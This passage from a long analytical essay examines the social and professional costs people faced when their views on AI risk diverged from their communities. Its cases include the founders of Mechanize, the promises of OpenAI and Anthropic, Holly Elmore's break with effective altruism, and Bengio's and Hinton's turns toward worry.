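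Invented numbers show what they disagree about. Suppose a funder thinks that a sceptical forecaster improves an organisation's work by 10 units, and that she would do 100 units of harm if she left to found a company that speeds up AI. If *p* is the chance that she does this, the funder's expected gain from her being there is

10 − 100 × *p*.

Suppose a funder expects 10 units of benefit from supporting a sceptic and 100 units of harm if she leaves to start an AI company. At a 2% chance of her doing so, the expected gain is 8. After three people have left one small organisation for the same start-up, the funder might raise its estimate to 12%, which turns the gain into a loss of 2. It would then have reason to reject the next sceptic who applies, even if she has never thought of founding anything, and the organisation would end up staffed by people who agree with one another. But if the funder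 thinks such a company would do only 20 units of harm, the expected gain at 12% is still 7.6, and it has no reason to avoid sceptics. How much the founders reduced trust therefore depends on how much harm people think Mechanize can do.

Several people thought the blame lay with Epoch's donors, its director or the AI safety community rather than with the founders of Mechanize. One argued that if donors had cared about the opinions of Epoch's staff, it was partly up to them to ask, or to demand some kind of guarantee. Another said the community had wrongly assumed that an organisation working near AI safety must care about it. A third thought Epoch's director should have avoided certain projects, such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, because companies can use such tests to improve their products. All three complaints concern unclear commitments, which Mechanize's founders partly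 inherited and partly caused.

### Does Mechanize make AI more dangerous?

In 2025 some forum members doubted that the company would matter. One wrote that AI start-ups with wildly ambitious goals are common and usually fail, and that much larger companies were already trying to automate work. Another, who disclosed an investment in Mechanize, was less afraid of economically useful AI than of the "geniuses in a data center" that the heads of the leading laboratories seemed to want.

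One critic, who thought Mechanize was less bad than others claimed, still argued that nobody could cheaply automate the whole economy without also helping others build AI that does AI research better than people can. Mechanize's early choice of software engineering strengthens that objection, since programming is a large part of AI research.

Google's interest has weakened the prediction that Mechanize would fade away, but it is weaker evidence about danger. A high price shows how badly Google wanted to catch up in coding. Google might have built similar simulations itself or bought them elsewhere, in which case the founders have barely sped up AI. The founders can't really use that defence, though, because they say that automation will bring great benefits and that people should have them sooner. If Mechanize doesn't speed up AI, it doesn't bring those benefits forward either.

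The founders' defence is that faster automation is good. Erdil has argued that a company can shape the preferences of its AI systems through training, which it can't do with its employees. One of the founders has said that human-level AI is 30 to 40 years away. If both claims are right, the benefits of automation come early and the danger is neither close nor very large. Someone who disagrees can say the founders are making a terrible mistake without accusing them of betrayal. One forum member made roughly this point, that people can do bad things because they have analysed a situation badly.

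But other people don't have to accept what someone does just because he is sincere. Barnett said he had been engaged in a "measured, academic disagreement", and a critic replied that he had stopped merely disagreeing when he founded a company. The critic wrote that philosophers may argue that existence is on balance bad, but society still cracks down on serial killers. The comparison is extreme, since Mechanize sells training software, but the distinction between arguing and acting is sound.

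### Is "traitor" the right word?

A forum member looked up Elmore's two words, "sellout" and "traitor". A sellout betrays their own principles for gain. The member argued that this didn't fit Barnett unless he was lying, because he thinks Mechanize is good for the world, or at least not bad. A traitor is gravely disloyal to someone or something. The member argued that Barnett had not betrayed effective altruism, whose principles he still endorsed, or the cause of AI safety, which he had never really bought into. Whether he had been disloyal to the safety community was "less obvious", since many people had thought of Epoch's staff as fellow members and felt betrayed. Even so, the member thought it wrong to call someone a traitor for reaching unorthodox but reasonable conclusions and acting on them.

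Another participant asked whether this set the bar so high that nobody could meet it. Someone suggested that "sellout" would fit a researcher who hid data in exchange for a job at an AI company. That person was warier of "traitor", which people in their home country use for those who, like them, hold anti-war views.

Leong took a middle position. He thought Elmore had said "what a lot of people were feeling", and he was willing to call the founding of Mechanize a betrayal of sorts. But he wouldn't use "traitor", because it defines a person by one act. Someone labeled a traitor has little to gain by explaining the act or making amends.

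Reactions in the thread were divided. Several people who disagreed with Barnett about AI criticised Elmore, and one said that she had let herself down. When Barnett's comment fell to −1, someone who found his defence unpersuasive asked others not to vote it below zero, so that people would still hear it. Marcus Abramovitch, a long-standing community member whom Welcome to the Jungle lists as one of Barnett's investors, took his side. But when Leong wrote that he was trying to prevent a repetition more than to attack the three founders, a reader asked why he shouldn't attack them, since they had "defected".

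Barnett said that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than the other values of effective altruism. The reactions partly support him. People defended his right to disagree, but his critics were angry about which way he had moved. If three Epoch employees had left to found a group campaigning for a pause, there would probably have been little debate about whether they had misused their donors' trust.

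### OpenAI's promises

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory meant to benefit humanity without needing to make money. Altman and Musk had both warned that superhuman AI might threaten human survival. Few of the founders belonged to the rationalist or effective altruist networks, but they borrowed the safety community's main argument, and in 2017 they accepted a grant from its largest funder.

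Yudkowsky objects to the founding of OpenAI itself. He has said that people working on AI had begun to cooperate, and that OpenAI's launch wrecked this by starting a race to get there first. On this view, the founders did the damage in 2015 and could not undo it by behaving well later.

Others complain about broken promises, which are easier to check because the founders wrote them down. In 2019 OpenAI's leaders set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. They also became much more secretive about how they built their strongest models. OpenAI's 2018 charter had gone further than its original announcement and promised to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Critics cite the charter when the companies race one another.

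OpenAI's leaders answer that building powerful AI costs far more than donors would give, that a non-profit still controls the business, and that releasing systems step by step gives society time to adapt. Musk, who started a rival AI company in 2023, sued OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which he had accepted that it would need to raise billions. The dispute is about contracts, charity law and control, so no verdict could settle whether the founders betrayed people who were worried about AI.

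### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic's founders were much closer to the safety community. In 2021 the Amodeis and the colleagues who had left OpenAI with them announced a company that would put safety first. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested.

Many people in the community came to believe that Anthropic's founders had promised not to push the frontier, the level of ability reached by the best existing AI systems. They had some grounds for this. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, and in 2023 it said it generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Some people who had talked to Amodei also recalled a policy of studying the strongest models privately and not being the first to release them. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than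 its rivals on most of the usual tests, LessWrong users accused the company of breaking its word.

The strongest version of the promise rests on private conversations, so outsiders can't check it. Listeners who wanted reassurance may also have missed that a company can decline to publish its methods and still build the best model on the market. But the founders were raising money and hiring from a community that cared intensely about this question, so they had good reason to correct a misunderstanding that worked in their favour.

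Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to those who care less. It also argues that safety researchers need access to the strongest models. But almost any developer can use this reasoning to justify almost any speed, as long as some rival is less careful.

By 2026 nobody could seriously claim that Anthropic was staying behind the frontier, so people now argue about whether its presence there helps. Daniel Filan's oil-company comparison is a criticism of Anthropic's founders as well as OpenAI's. Defenders gained an argument in September, when the heads of rival laboratories agreed that development should slow, because a company that was not a major developer could not have joined in. Critics can answer that without these companies there would be much less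 development to slow, and that agreeing to slow down does not mean the laboratories will do it.

### What the three cases share

| | OpenAI (2015) | Anthropic (2021) | Mechanize (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' stated view of the danger | Serious | Serious | Overstated |
| Support from safety donors | A grant two years after the founding | Early investment | Grants to the founders' previous employer |
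| What critics say the founders promised | A non-profit that would not race | To stay behind the frontier | To serve Epoch's donors' aims |
| Where the promise appears | Published documents | Partly in print, partly in private talks | Nowhere explicit |
| Founders' defence | Safe AI needs vast sums of money | Careful developers should be in front | Faster automation benefits people sooner |

In each case, people or money from a community that feared advanced AI helped build it. The founders say they believed in what they were doing, and their critics can rarely prove otherwise. Apart from the written commitments at OpenAI, the critics are mostly trying to enforce expectations that nobody spelled out.

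The evidence of a broken promise is strongest against OpenAI and weakest against Mechanize. Anthropic's founders have almost certainly sped up AI more than Mechanize's have, because their company is much larger. Yet Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, both formerly of Open Philanthropy, could join Anthropic, and its employees still go to effective altruism conferences. If the community judged people only by how much they sped up AI, Barnett should have been treated far better than the Amodeis.

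One explanation is that people judge founders by what they say they believe. There is some reason for this, since a founder who fears catastrophe may stop when stopping matters, while one who thinks the danger is overstated sees less reason to. But a founder can easily profess fear, and outsiders can't test whether it is sincere until that moment arrives. Forgiving the worried and condemning the unworried also gives people in Barnett's position a reason to keep quiet about their opinions, as Glenn Loury's account of self-censorship would predict.

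Money may be another explanation. Anthropic's staff and early investors are among the community's actual or likely donors, so a complete break with Anthropic would be expensive for many people. Mechanize offered the community no comparable source of funding.

Money also influences opinions before anyone founds a company. One forum member worried that optimists easily find well-paid opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic. People who become less afraid of AI can take jobs building it at salaries few safety organisations can match, while those who become more afraid usually have to give up such salaries. Social disapproval counteracts this incentive, and its defenders could say that the community would lose far more people to AI companies without it. But disapproval is crude because it falls on sceptics who only write essays as well as those about to become rich.

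Ines could draw conflicting lessons from the three cases. Barnett's long public record persuaded several of his critics that he had deceived no one, so she would do well to publish her doubts before she accepts another grant. But a funder who remembers Mechanize may read them and decide not to give her a grant.

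## What does it cost to demand more than the safety community does?

Holly Elmore, who called Tamay Besiroglu a traitor for founding Mechanize, moved in the opposite direction from him, and she says she lost a job and a community she loved as a result. She wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and she thinks nobody who takes the danger seriously should work for the companies building it. Many people in the safety community share her fear but reject one or both of those demands. Her case is unusually well documented because she wrote about the break while it was happening. This account therefore relies largely on her side of the story, along with public replies from people who disagreed with her.

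### From organiser to outsider

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she organised effective altruists. She later worked at Rethink Priorities, a research group whose main client, she says, was Open Philanthropy. In December 2022, soon after FTX collapsed, she was still defending the movement. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of her short posts, she asked members not to take out their dismay on one another's organisations and predicted that effective altruism would survive.

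The release of ChatGPT changed Elmore's priorities. In Liron Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview from mid-2026, she explained that if companies had reached fluent language simply by using more computing power, little stood in the way of their going much further. In 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause, and polls found that most American adults favoured one. When Elmore had earlier asked community members why they didn't take the danger to the public, they had told her that it sounded weird and would make the community look bad. Now the public seemed willing to listen, but the people around her still weren't interested. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI and is separate from the global group PauseAI. She writes that this work forced her to quit her job, but she doesn't say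 that her employer pushed her out.

An early quarrel was over the accuracy of PauseAI US's message at a February 2024 protest at OpenAI. The company had revised its usage policy (the rules its customers must follow) and had begun working with the Pentagon, but Elmore's press release said that it had changed its charter, a far more serious step. She spent hours correcting the mistake and told the protesters about it. Mikhail Samin, who had taken part, sent her a draft essay the same night arguing that the corrected message was still misleading. He wrote that OpenAI's only Pentagon work was on open-source cybersecurity tools, along with talks about preventing suicide among veterans. He wanted the community to find a way to prevent such decisions about messaging.

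Elmore answered that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need anyone's approval. She had spent hours helping Samin with his own projects and entertaining him in Berkeley. She wrote that she spent part of what should have been a celebration sobbing in a bathroom. Samin said he was extremely sad about that, but he published his criticism. He had a fair point, since a protester who knew only the slogan could easily have imagined OpenAI building weapons, but he was also asking a community to police an organisation it did not run.

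By April 2025 Elmore was criticising members themselves. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she wrote that anyone working at a leading AI company in the hope of influencing it was deluded and should quit. She thought the old advice to join a laboratory had made some sense when the companies were small. But she argued that one new employee among a thousand would not influence a company that was racing its rivals and answered to investors, and would instead be changed by working there.

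The post finished on 2 karma. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose reply reached 52, said he had downvoted it because it pushed readers towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. He also said that its claim of inevitable corruption did not match his impression of the people he knew. In a comment that reached 41, another reader, Jason, took no position on whether people should quit but drew two hypotheses from the post: that people underestimate how much money and prestige shape their judgment, and that they overestimate their influence on others. Forum members were apparently willing to consider her ideas when someone else put them politely.

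Two months later Elmore accused effective altruists of a "serious courage problem" and of caring more about belonging to a technical elite than about the world. The accusation was hardly polite, yet it reached 39 karma. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with courage himself, especially while at OpenAI. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who sometimes works with the labs, said the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. So tone can't fully explain the reception of the April post. People may find it easier to agree that their community lacks courage than that their friends should resign.

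### Carlsmith's reasons, and "Sellout"

In November 2025 Elmore answered Joe Carlsmith's long explanation of his recent move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic with one word on X, "Sellout." Carlsmith's work at Open Philanthropy had included a report on whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training, according to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

Carlsmith put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence and that a wiser, better coordinated world would not allow any of them to try. He supported global restrictions until people understood how to build it safely. In mid-2026 Elmore put her p(doom) at 50 to 60%, and she too wants a global agreement. They disagree mainly about what work a person with those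 beliefs should do.

His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought the work suited his training in philosophy and could matter in unforeseen ways, though he conceded that most of the danger probably comes from AIs that disobey such documents. He also wanted to see from the inside what he had written about from a distance. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, but he did not think his decision depended on that, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

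That last argument can be written as a sum. Let *V* be the good or harm the company does, *s* the proportion by which one employee strengthens it, *w* the good that his own project does, and *c* the harm from things that he and others don't say because of his job. His total effect is

*s* × *V* + *w* − *c*.

Suppose the company does 1,000 units of harm and he makes it 0.1% more effective, which adds 1 unit of harm. If his project does 3 units of good and his reduced candour does half a unit of harm, he still does 1.5 units of good on net.

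Elmore disputes almost every term. When a reader of her April post asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left the laboratories, she said that almost nothing there would change, which implies that *s* and *w* are both close to zero. She thinks *c* is large because people other than the employee also keep quiet, some because they hope to work at a laboratory one day and others because they trust friends who already do. If ten friends each hold back criticism worth 0.3 units, *c* rises by 3 and the total falls to −1.5. One reader wondered why companies would pay such high salaries to people who made no difference. Another suggested Elmore meant that these employees did not make the companies safer, though they might still help sell products. If so, *s* is larger than she implied, which strengthens her case as long as the company is harmful.

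Nobody has measured *c*. Carlsmith negotiated terms to keep his share of it small. He needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would treat losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He also said social pressure could still distort what he wrote. His terms cannot do much about his friends' reluctance to criticise his employer.

Readers on LessWrong asked about money, and one wondered why Carlsmith would accept shares in the company when he might someday have to judge that it should stop training its models. He agreed that the conflict was real, but weighed it against the money he could give away, his own security and his ability to help his family. He decided to take the shares for now and keep thinking about it. This is the best evidence for Elmore's word "sellout", although it is public only because he discussed it openly. But a forum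 member in the Mechanize argument defined a sellout as someone who betrays his own principles. Carlsmith says he believes that safety researchers can do good inside such companies, so by that definition the word fits only if he doesn't really believe this.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn collected the gloomiest passages from Carlsmith's post and wrote that Carlsmith was tying himself in knots to justify something he knew "deep down" to be unconscionable. Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. When Colbourn counted the votes on his criticism, 16 readers had disagreed and three had agreed. Carlsmith's post reached 137 karma, and one commenter called him exceptionally thoughtful, altruistic and earnest. Colbourn made a better point when he said that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the companies as a lobbyist or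 diplomat for an international treaty.

Elmore told Shapira that she could not stand this praise. In her view, Carlsmith had listed the reasons against taking the job, taken it anyway, and been congratulated for his honesty. She speculated that he had let himself be weak partly because "there wasn't gonna be a punishment". She wanted there to be a social cost, and she imposed one herself. She said she had not expected the word to strike such a nerve, and that it more or less began her "call-out phase", though she had called Besiroglu a traitor seven months earlier.

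### The farewell and the replies

In a forum thread near the end of 2025, Elmore said that effective altruism had been like an extended family, that it had forced her to choose between it and doing the right thing, and that the break had done her a lot of emotional damage. She had mostly stopped commenting after moderators reprimanded her for being upset that so many members were part of the problem. She was afraid of losing her account and felt that she could not make her case if it made people feel bad.

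She also blamed Open Philanthropy for not funding work on a pause. She said its staff gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023, and she now believes they were protecting Anthropic. Her evidence for this motive is circumstantial, mostly the family and career ties between the two organisations and the number of people who train in safety research and then join AI companies. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy could have refused for any reason from strong opposition to a judgment that the group fell just short of the standard for a grant.

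People who feared AI also had reasons to be wary of an early pause. Denkenberger, a forum member, quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who had argued that a pause would achieve far more later, when AI systems were more dangerous, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the political will for a later one. Elmore said Shulman had told her he meant only unilateral pauses. Denkenberger replied with a quotation in which Shulman also preferred to put political effort into other measures first. A funder who accepted that argument would turn down PauseAI US without wanting to punish anyone.

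Her organisation survived the refusal. It had three staff, a budget of about $440,000, and money from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders concerned with catastrophic risks. In the forum's 2024 vote on how to divide a donation fund, it ranked well but narrowly missed receiving money, though some readers donated separately after following the discussion. Elmore thought that answering the forum's very demanding questions had been worth her time financially, but that trying to persuade its readers was no longer worth the effort.

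By the end of December she had published her farewell, *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*. She wrote that she had been a hypocrite for telling people they could not reform AI companies from the inside while trying to reform effective altruism from the inside. She would no longer go to parties where she had to be nice to members' "compromised friends". Employees of AI labs could not be her friends, but they could contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving.

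If friendships with laboratory staff keep people quiet, refusing them makes some sense. But following the rule means giving up relationships. Suppose that Ines, the invented researcher with nine ties inside the community, had become more worried instead of less, and that three of those ties were to people at AI companies. Following Elmore's rule would end those three. If each of the other six had a 10% chance of being strained, Ines could expect to lose or strain 3.6 ties, compared with 0.9 if she had only published an essay. Most of that loss would be self-imposed. People who become less worried seldom face this choice, because few of them think it wrong to be friends with safety researchers.

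The rule also affects people who have done nothing that Elmore objects to. One reader of the farewell had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, and did not think "writing off people like me is a good idea". The donor agreed that effective altruists who work on AI development should stop, but thought it unfair to treat everyone as though they did. Another reader mentioned a poll in which very few forum users wanted to accelerate AI. A third answered that the post was aimed at people who believe AI companies may well kill everyone but are still friendly with them or take their salaries.

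That third reader disagreed with Elmore overall, though not very confidently. The reader wrote that people did not oppose jobs at AI laboratories more loudly mainly because of "social conformity and fear of social risk", but added that most members cannot judge whether working from the inside helps, and so defer to people who think it does. Members who defer for this reason are not acting out of fear, and may be sincere but wrong. Kokotajlo and Kran described something closer to fear, but both already sympathised with Elmore, and nobody in these exchanges had asked the people who kept quiet.

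Members had objected for months to how Elmore argued. In the earlier thread she told readers that they were "just wrong" and did not care about finding out what was right. One reader, who was undecided about a pause and not an self-identified effective altruist, found it hard to consider her case while she treated him as an opponent. When a supporter doubted that her tone would win people over, she accused him of threatening not to care about the problem. Someone who had worked with the supporter on a project about grassroots lobbying of Congress replied that he backed her strategy and that she was attacking the wrong people.

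She had defenders too. One thought her tone appealed to people who cared about AI but felt they had to stay quiet to remain in the movement. Another argued that effective altruists had borrowed too many of LessWrong's habits, and that finding the exact point of disagreement had become a substitute for political action. Even a critic who had muted her on X more than a year earlier called her a person of courage and integrity. It is hard to say how much of the hostility came from her opinions and how much from her manner. But a campaigner who believes her friends are helping to endanger everyone can't easily be polite about it, and some of those friends will be insulted however politely she says it.

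### Pause advocates and their neighbours in 2026

In 2026 some of the community's most respected figures moved closer to Elmore's position. Transformer reported that she and Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at the March protest outside Anthropic's office. The month before, Soares and Yudkowsky had hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Elmore told Shapira that MIRI and PauseAI US had the same top goal, an international treaty, though she thought Yudkowsky had taken longer than necessary to adopt it.

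She still had grievances. In 2025 she had organised launch events for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the cool reaction on LessWrong shocked her. She felt that readers there were more excited by critiques of the book than by its chance of reaching the public. According to Shapira, the site's team answered that its purpose was to share new ideas, not to promote books. By mid-2026 she had left San Francisco for Washington, where her group now focuses on helping voters talk to their representatives.

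Other people concerned about AI still thought a popular movement was a mistake. Anton Leicht, a prominent commentator, told Transformer he worried that a badly run movement could squander the field's credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He also expected a broad campaign to drop extinction in favour of more popular complaints, such as data centres. The man arrested after the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home that spring had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, which gave cautious people another reason to keep their distance. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Elmore said the man had used the global group's server but never completed the steps to join. She also said she received frightening comments after a critic blamed the movement's rhetoric.

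People who use violent language can also lose their jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he described burning down the AI companies' laboratories as the right response to their race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people who understood the risk would want to shut AI down. An organisation that wants to influence legislators could hardly have kept him as its spokesman.

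Elmore's allies don't always agree with her. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, objected when she publicly guessed at an opponent's private motives, and thought critics owed people the benefit of the doubt. Elmore replied that the AI industry depends on getting the benefit of the doubt. She has also suggested that people building superintelligence could one day face an international trial, as the Nazis did at Nuremberg, hoping that employees would imagine it and leave. Shapira preferred to make the work illegal and punish only people who continued afterwards.

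Elmore also limits the tactics she accepts. One forum member blamed PauseAI after hearing that a protester had interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer, but later learned that the protester came from a different group, Stop AI. Elmore replied that she had thrown Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts.

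## What does it cost to become more worried among people who want faster AI?

Holly Elmore broke with people who shared most of her fears, but when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became afraid of AI in early 2023, most of his colleagues saw little to fear. He had spent his career on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In the summer of 2023 he described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an unusually frank essay for a scientist of his standing.

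### Bengio's account

For most of his career Bengio thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI, and understood the argument but didn't feel it had much to do with his own work. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason. When OpenAI released ChatGPT he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 seemed to reason better still, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

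An earlier arrival date alone raises a person's p(doom), but Bengio also came to think the technology itself was more dangerous. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

He said the hardest part was what this implied about him, because he had built his identity around the idea that his research was good for people. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb". He believes that researchers naturally push such thoughts away or look for reassuring arguments, and he admits he did so for years. Some days he wished he could go back to not thinking about it.

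Bengio also writes that it is difficult to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others", but he doesn't name anyone who held it against him. Most of the harm he describes is to his self-image. The one clear harm from outside came from a BBC headline, which reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never told anyone this. He had told the BBC only that the question was emotionally challenging for people who had built careers on AI.

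Some of his colleagues also had a professional reason for their discomfort. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, he said they were uneasy because he couldn't simulate the danger as a climate scientist simulates warming. His essay compares this with a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who put the chance at about 10%, thought that meant playing it down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

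Machine learning researchers learn, as Fermi did, to be cautious about claims they can't measure. One who announces a danger he can't measure breaks this norm, even if he is right to want precautions. Some of the disapproval that worried researchers met in 2023 may therefore have come from standards of evidence, and a colleague who made unmeasurable claims about AI curing all disease would have met it just as much. Optimists probably met less of it in practice, though, since optimistic forecasts were common in the field and seldom hurt anyone's standing.

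### The quarrel with LeCun

Hinton left Google in May 2023, a few weeks after Bengio first spoke out. Bengio told TIME that they had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Hinton said he had resigned so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He was 75 and had begun to find detailed technical work difficult, so he gave up much less by leaving than a researcher of 30 would have.

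LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, often said that both of his old friends were wrong. He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that language models were a long way from human ability, and that engineers would gradually make advanced AI safe, as they had done with jet engines. In June 2023 he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Most of the audience thought it does, both before and after the debate, though the vote moved slightly towards LeCun and Mitchell.

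By the autumn they were also arguing about who benefited from the warnings. Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, had suggested that big companies were spreading fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden open-source rivals. Hinton replied on X that his departure from Google did not fit this theory. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping companies that wanted to keep AI research under lock and key. He was warning them that the wrong people would use their honest beliefs, not accusing them of dishonesty. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, because his company released its models openly.

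Hinton's reply is strong because he had given up pay, which gives Glenn Loury's suspicious listener less reason to take him for an opportunist. But only people who can afford to resign can use this defence. Anyone who stays in the industry and warns about it can be accused of protecting or advertising their employer.

### What Bengio and Hinton lost and gained

Neither man seems to have lost much that other people could take away. Bengio was a long-established professor at the University of Montreal, and the freedom of that position protected him. He told TIME that he had turned down industry because he wanted "to be free in what I do". In 2023 he testified before the US Senate, and in November he was chosen to lead the first international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors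 who included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, two of the safety community's main funders. Few people who become less worried get that kind of support for their new work.

Hinton's audience also grew, and it grew again when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. The prize was for research he had done decades earlier, not for his warnings, but he used it to repeat them.

David Krueger's early career is a better guide to what an unknown researcher faced. Around 2013 he was a master's student of Bengio's and already worried about losing control of AI. Bengio told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention". Nobody seems to have punished Krueger, but his supervisor did not take up the subject Krueger cared about most. Krueger is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. In September 2026 he called for an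 immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. His career turned out well, but other students may have shared his fear and chosen safer thesis topics, and there is no record of them.

It's hard to say how much Bengio and Hinton made it easier for others to speak. In the interview Bengio joked that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from 0.1% to "maybe" 5%. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, with Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list. Yet surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 all found a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If the typical researcher's estimate barely changed, many signatories had probably been worried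 privately before they signed.

Timur Kuran's theory predicts this pattern, but there is also a simpler explanation. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, according to Obsolete. A 5% risk is more urgent when it is 13 years closer, so even people who had never been afraid to speak had a new reason to speak up. The surveys didn't sample the same people each time or cover whether they were afraid to speak.

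### "Doomer" and "decel"

People who become more worried in techno-optimist circles risk being called a "doomer" or a "decel". "Doomer" was already an insult for people who expected society to collapse from oil shortages or climate change. Applied to AI, it literally means someone who expects catastrophe, but people also use it for those who put the danger at 5% and want companies to test their models. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", spread among e/acc accounts on X and sounds like "incel". It refers to someone's side in the debate, whatever they believe about extinction, so a person who has no fear of AI can be called a decel for supporting a licensing rule. To anyone who accepts Marc Andreessen's argument that slowing AI will lead to preventable deaths, calling someone a decel also implies that they are doing harm.

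Marta, as we can call the engineer from the first section, works at a start-up whose investors admire Andreessen. Her p(doom) has risen from 1% to 5%, and she would like outsiders to test powerful models before release. Her colleagues know "doomers" mainly from X. Suppose they apply the word to 100 people there, of whom 20 think catastrophe is nearly certain and want a ban, while the other 80 think roughly what Marta thinks. If each of the 20 posts ten times a week and each of the 80 posts once a fortnight, Marta's colleagues see 200 posts a week from the 20 and 40 from the 80. People who want a ban therefore write 83% of the posts but make up only 20% of the group. When a colleague calls Marta a doomer, he is probably thinking of someone she disagrees with, and he may not realise that they disagree.

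Some writers preemptively reject the label "doomer". In April 2023 Sarah Constantin published a post called "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", and in 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball subtitled an essay "Why I am Not a Doomer".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has warned about AI for years, told readers to avoid "doomerism" in his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. The blogger thezvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the word was a slur that lowered the status of anyone more worried than Amodei. Amodei's point that dramatic claims without evidence can provoke a backlash was reasonable, but he could have made it without the insult.

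By September, Amodei was being called a doomer himself. Paul Barrett's *Making Sense of AI Dread? Don't Get Distracted by Doomer CEOs or the China Canard* (2026) applied the word to executives like him and Sam Altman. Barrett wants more regulation and regards their talk of apocalypse as misdirection. A techno-optimist can thus use "doomer" to mean a sincere fanatic, while a critic of the industry can use it to mean an insincere salesman.

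### Optimists who became more worried in public

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, argued soon after ChatGPT's release that language models would not destroy humanity. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they could kill everyone only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. In early 2026, he wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had overlooked computer code, which is also a language, and that models that write and run code can do much more than talk. He is now most afraid that a terrorist could get an AI to design a hundred extremely deadly viruses and hack automated laboratories to make them. He still considers a robot uprising a distant prospect, and expects a very intelligent AI to see that peaceful coexistence would serve it better than genocide.

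Smith described himself as "a lot more worried" than three years earlier. The reaction he reported was mild. Several readers asked why he had changed his mind, and part of his answer was that his pet rabbit had been ill and he had been in a bad mood. A commenter who had criticised his posts in 2023 thanked him for writing the new one. People on the worried side welcomed him, and Shapira had him back on his show for a second debate. Its listed topics included whether Eliezer Yudkowsky should get credit for his earlier predictions and whether people needed to be more scared. A convert may find that his new allies want him to acknowledge that they were right before he was, and then to become more worried still.

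Constantin also withdrew an argument without changing sides. Her 2023 post depended on the claim that current methods would not produce whatever makes human or animal intelligence work. In *Rethinking AI* she says she no longer believes this and expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later. But she also says she still doesn't feel worried and still sympathizes mostly with AI developers. If a social circle cares more about which side people are on than about what they forecast, a change like hers should do little harm to her standing there.

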